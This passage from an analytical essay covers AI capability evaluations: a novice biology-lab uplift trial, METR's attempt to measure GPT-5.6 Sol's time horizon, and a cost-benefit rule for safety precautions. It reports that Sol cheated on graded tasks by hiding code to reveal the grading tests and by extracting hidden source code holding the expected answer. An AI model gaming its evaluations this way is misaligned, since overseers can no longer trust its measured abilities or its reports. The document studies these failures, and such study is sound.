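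Other results point to a modest benefit. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models completed the step. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis of all the tasks together. It suggests that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

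The trial could also have had a different result with better models, or with people who were better at using them. The participants began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which often gave them wrong DNA sequences when they tried to assemble the pieces. Two in five never showed a model a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

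No later experiment of this kind has settled the matter. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out simulated laboratory work by itself, including changing the DNA of three harmless organisms. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested the same model before its release and found it highly capable, with some gains and some losses compared with earlier models but no distinct step up (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, December 2026). Neither test measures what a novice could do in a real laboratory with the model's help.

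Anthropic does not contradict the trial when it treats its 2026 models as having CB-1 capabilities. The trial did not show a large effect from 2025 models, but that does not show that later models have no effect.

### Three time horizons for one model

The novices produced too few successes to measure, whereas the difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol was deciding what counted as a success. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon (METR, 2026). This is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate answers to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that explained the expected answer.

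| How METR treats the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what its tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and which one to use depends partly on the question being asked. Counting cheating attempts as failures may underrate the model, because it might have been able to do the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for software it didn't write. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work.

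METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models at software and research, and that it wouldn't let anyone fully automate AI research. It based this on Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in what models can do. This is a sensible way to reason when one measurement fails, though it relies partly on the developer's figures and on the trend continuing. OpenAI's own assessment in July was that Sol was below even the High threshold for AI self-improvement. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had a model above that threshold by November, so the claim that its models were below it held for about four months.

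### When a precaution is worth its cost

A developer doesn't need to settle whether a model has a capability in order to decide what to do. Let p be the probability that it has the capability, C the cost of a precaution, and L the average loss that the precaution would avert if the model does have it. The precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than C, which means when

p > C / L

Suppose that releasing a model with a certain hacking ability, without extra safeguards, would carry a one in ten chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage, for an average loss of $10 billion. If the safeguards would prevent 80% of that loss, then L, the loss they prevent, is $8 billion. If they cost $200 million, including the delay, the developer should use them whenever p, the probability that the model has the ability, is above 2.5%.

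A developer who is 95% sure that the model lacks the ability should therefore still use the safeguards, because they prevent $400 million of damage on average and cost $200 million. Acting on the claim "this model can't do it" would be a mistake, even though the claim would be right 19 times out of 20.

The rule also shows how good a test must be before a developer can drop the precaution. Suppose p is 5%, and a test would reveal the ability with probability d if the model had it. If the test doesn't reveal the ability, p falls below the 2.5% threshold as long as d is more than about 51%, which a fairly crude test can achieve. But if the possible loss is a hundred times larger, the threshold drops to 0.025%, and d has to be more than 99.5%. Few people would claim that their prompts and further training are that reliable at bringing out an ability, so an inability argument that is good enough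 for a small harm may be too weak for a very large one.

Clymer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without putting a value on the harm. They suggest that regulators limit the probability of catastrophe, for example to 0.1% over the period a model is in use, with lower limits for worse outcomes. In the hacking example, the chance of an attack without safeguards is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. If the safeguards stop four in five attacks, the chance falls to 0.1%, exactly the limit.

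The numbers in such a calculation are guesses, and people have reasons to guess in their own favour. A company pays most of C itself, but other people suffer most of L. If the company in the example would lose only $500 million of the $8 billion, through lawsuits and lost customers, the precaution would save it money only if p were above 40%.

Precautions burden other people too. OpenAI admits that the restrictions on GPT-6.2 hinder some legitimate security research, according to Infobae. If defenders find fewer flaws as a result, C should include that effect. Someone who sets L high enough can use the rule to justify almost any precaution against almost any capability, so the estimate of p needs evidence.

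### Can the wording hide weak evidence?

When a company says it "cannot rule out" a capability, its claim is very hard to prove wrong. After OpenAI's announcement in August, Ali (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's Astra may be 'Critical.' The proof is still private* that the company hadn't published key test results. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had seen strong signs of a Critical capability or just hadn't finished testing.

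A precaution needs less evidence than a finding. If the rule requires OpenAI to act at a probability of 2.5%, OpenAI would be wrong to wait until it can prove its case to the public. That justifies pausing the work and saying why, but not leaving the question open indefinitely. OpenAI published a firmer conclusion, with some of its evidence, within a month. The August announcement would have been more useful with a rough probability and a list of the results that would have led OpenAI to rule the capability out.

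Another complaint is that calling a model too dangerous to release freely is good advertising. A customer who hears that Astra can break into well-protected systems may conclude that it must also be very good at ordinary programming. OpenAI can answer that it delayed training, restricted the product and accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. These are real disadvantages, but a company might accept them for the publicity.

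Evidence from people who don't work for the company is a better check on its claims. Mozilla had no obvious reason to exaggerate when it classified the Firefox flaws as severe. SecureBio's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was no distinct step up in biology didn't make the product look more impressive. SecureBio also found that an early version, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. However, outside testers aren't always fully independent. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on Sol. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

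Companies can also gain from wording that makes a model sound less capable, because a model below a threshold needs fewer restrictions. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to describe a model that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support, but Anthropic changed it to describe one that could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may well be one, but the new threshold sounds harder to meet. A model that Anthropic places below CB-2 today might have met the original version.
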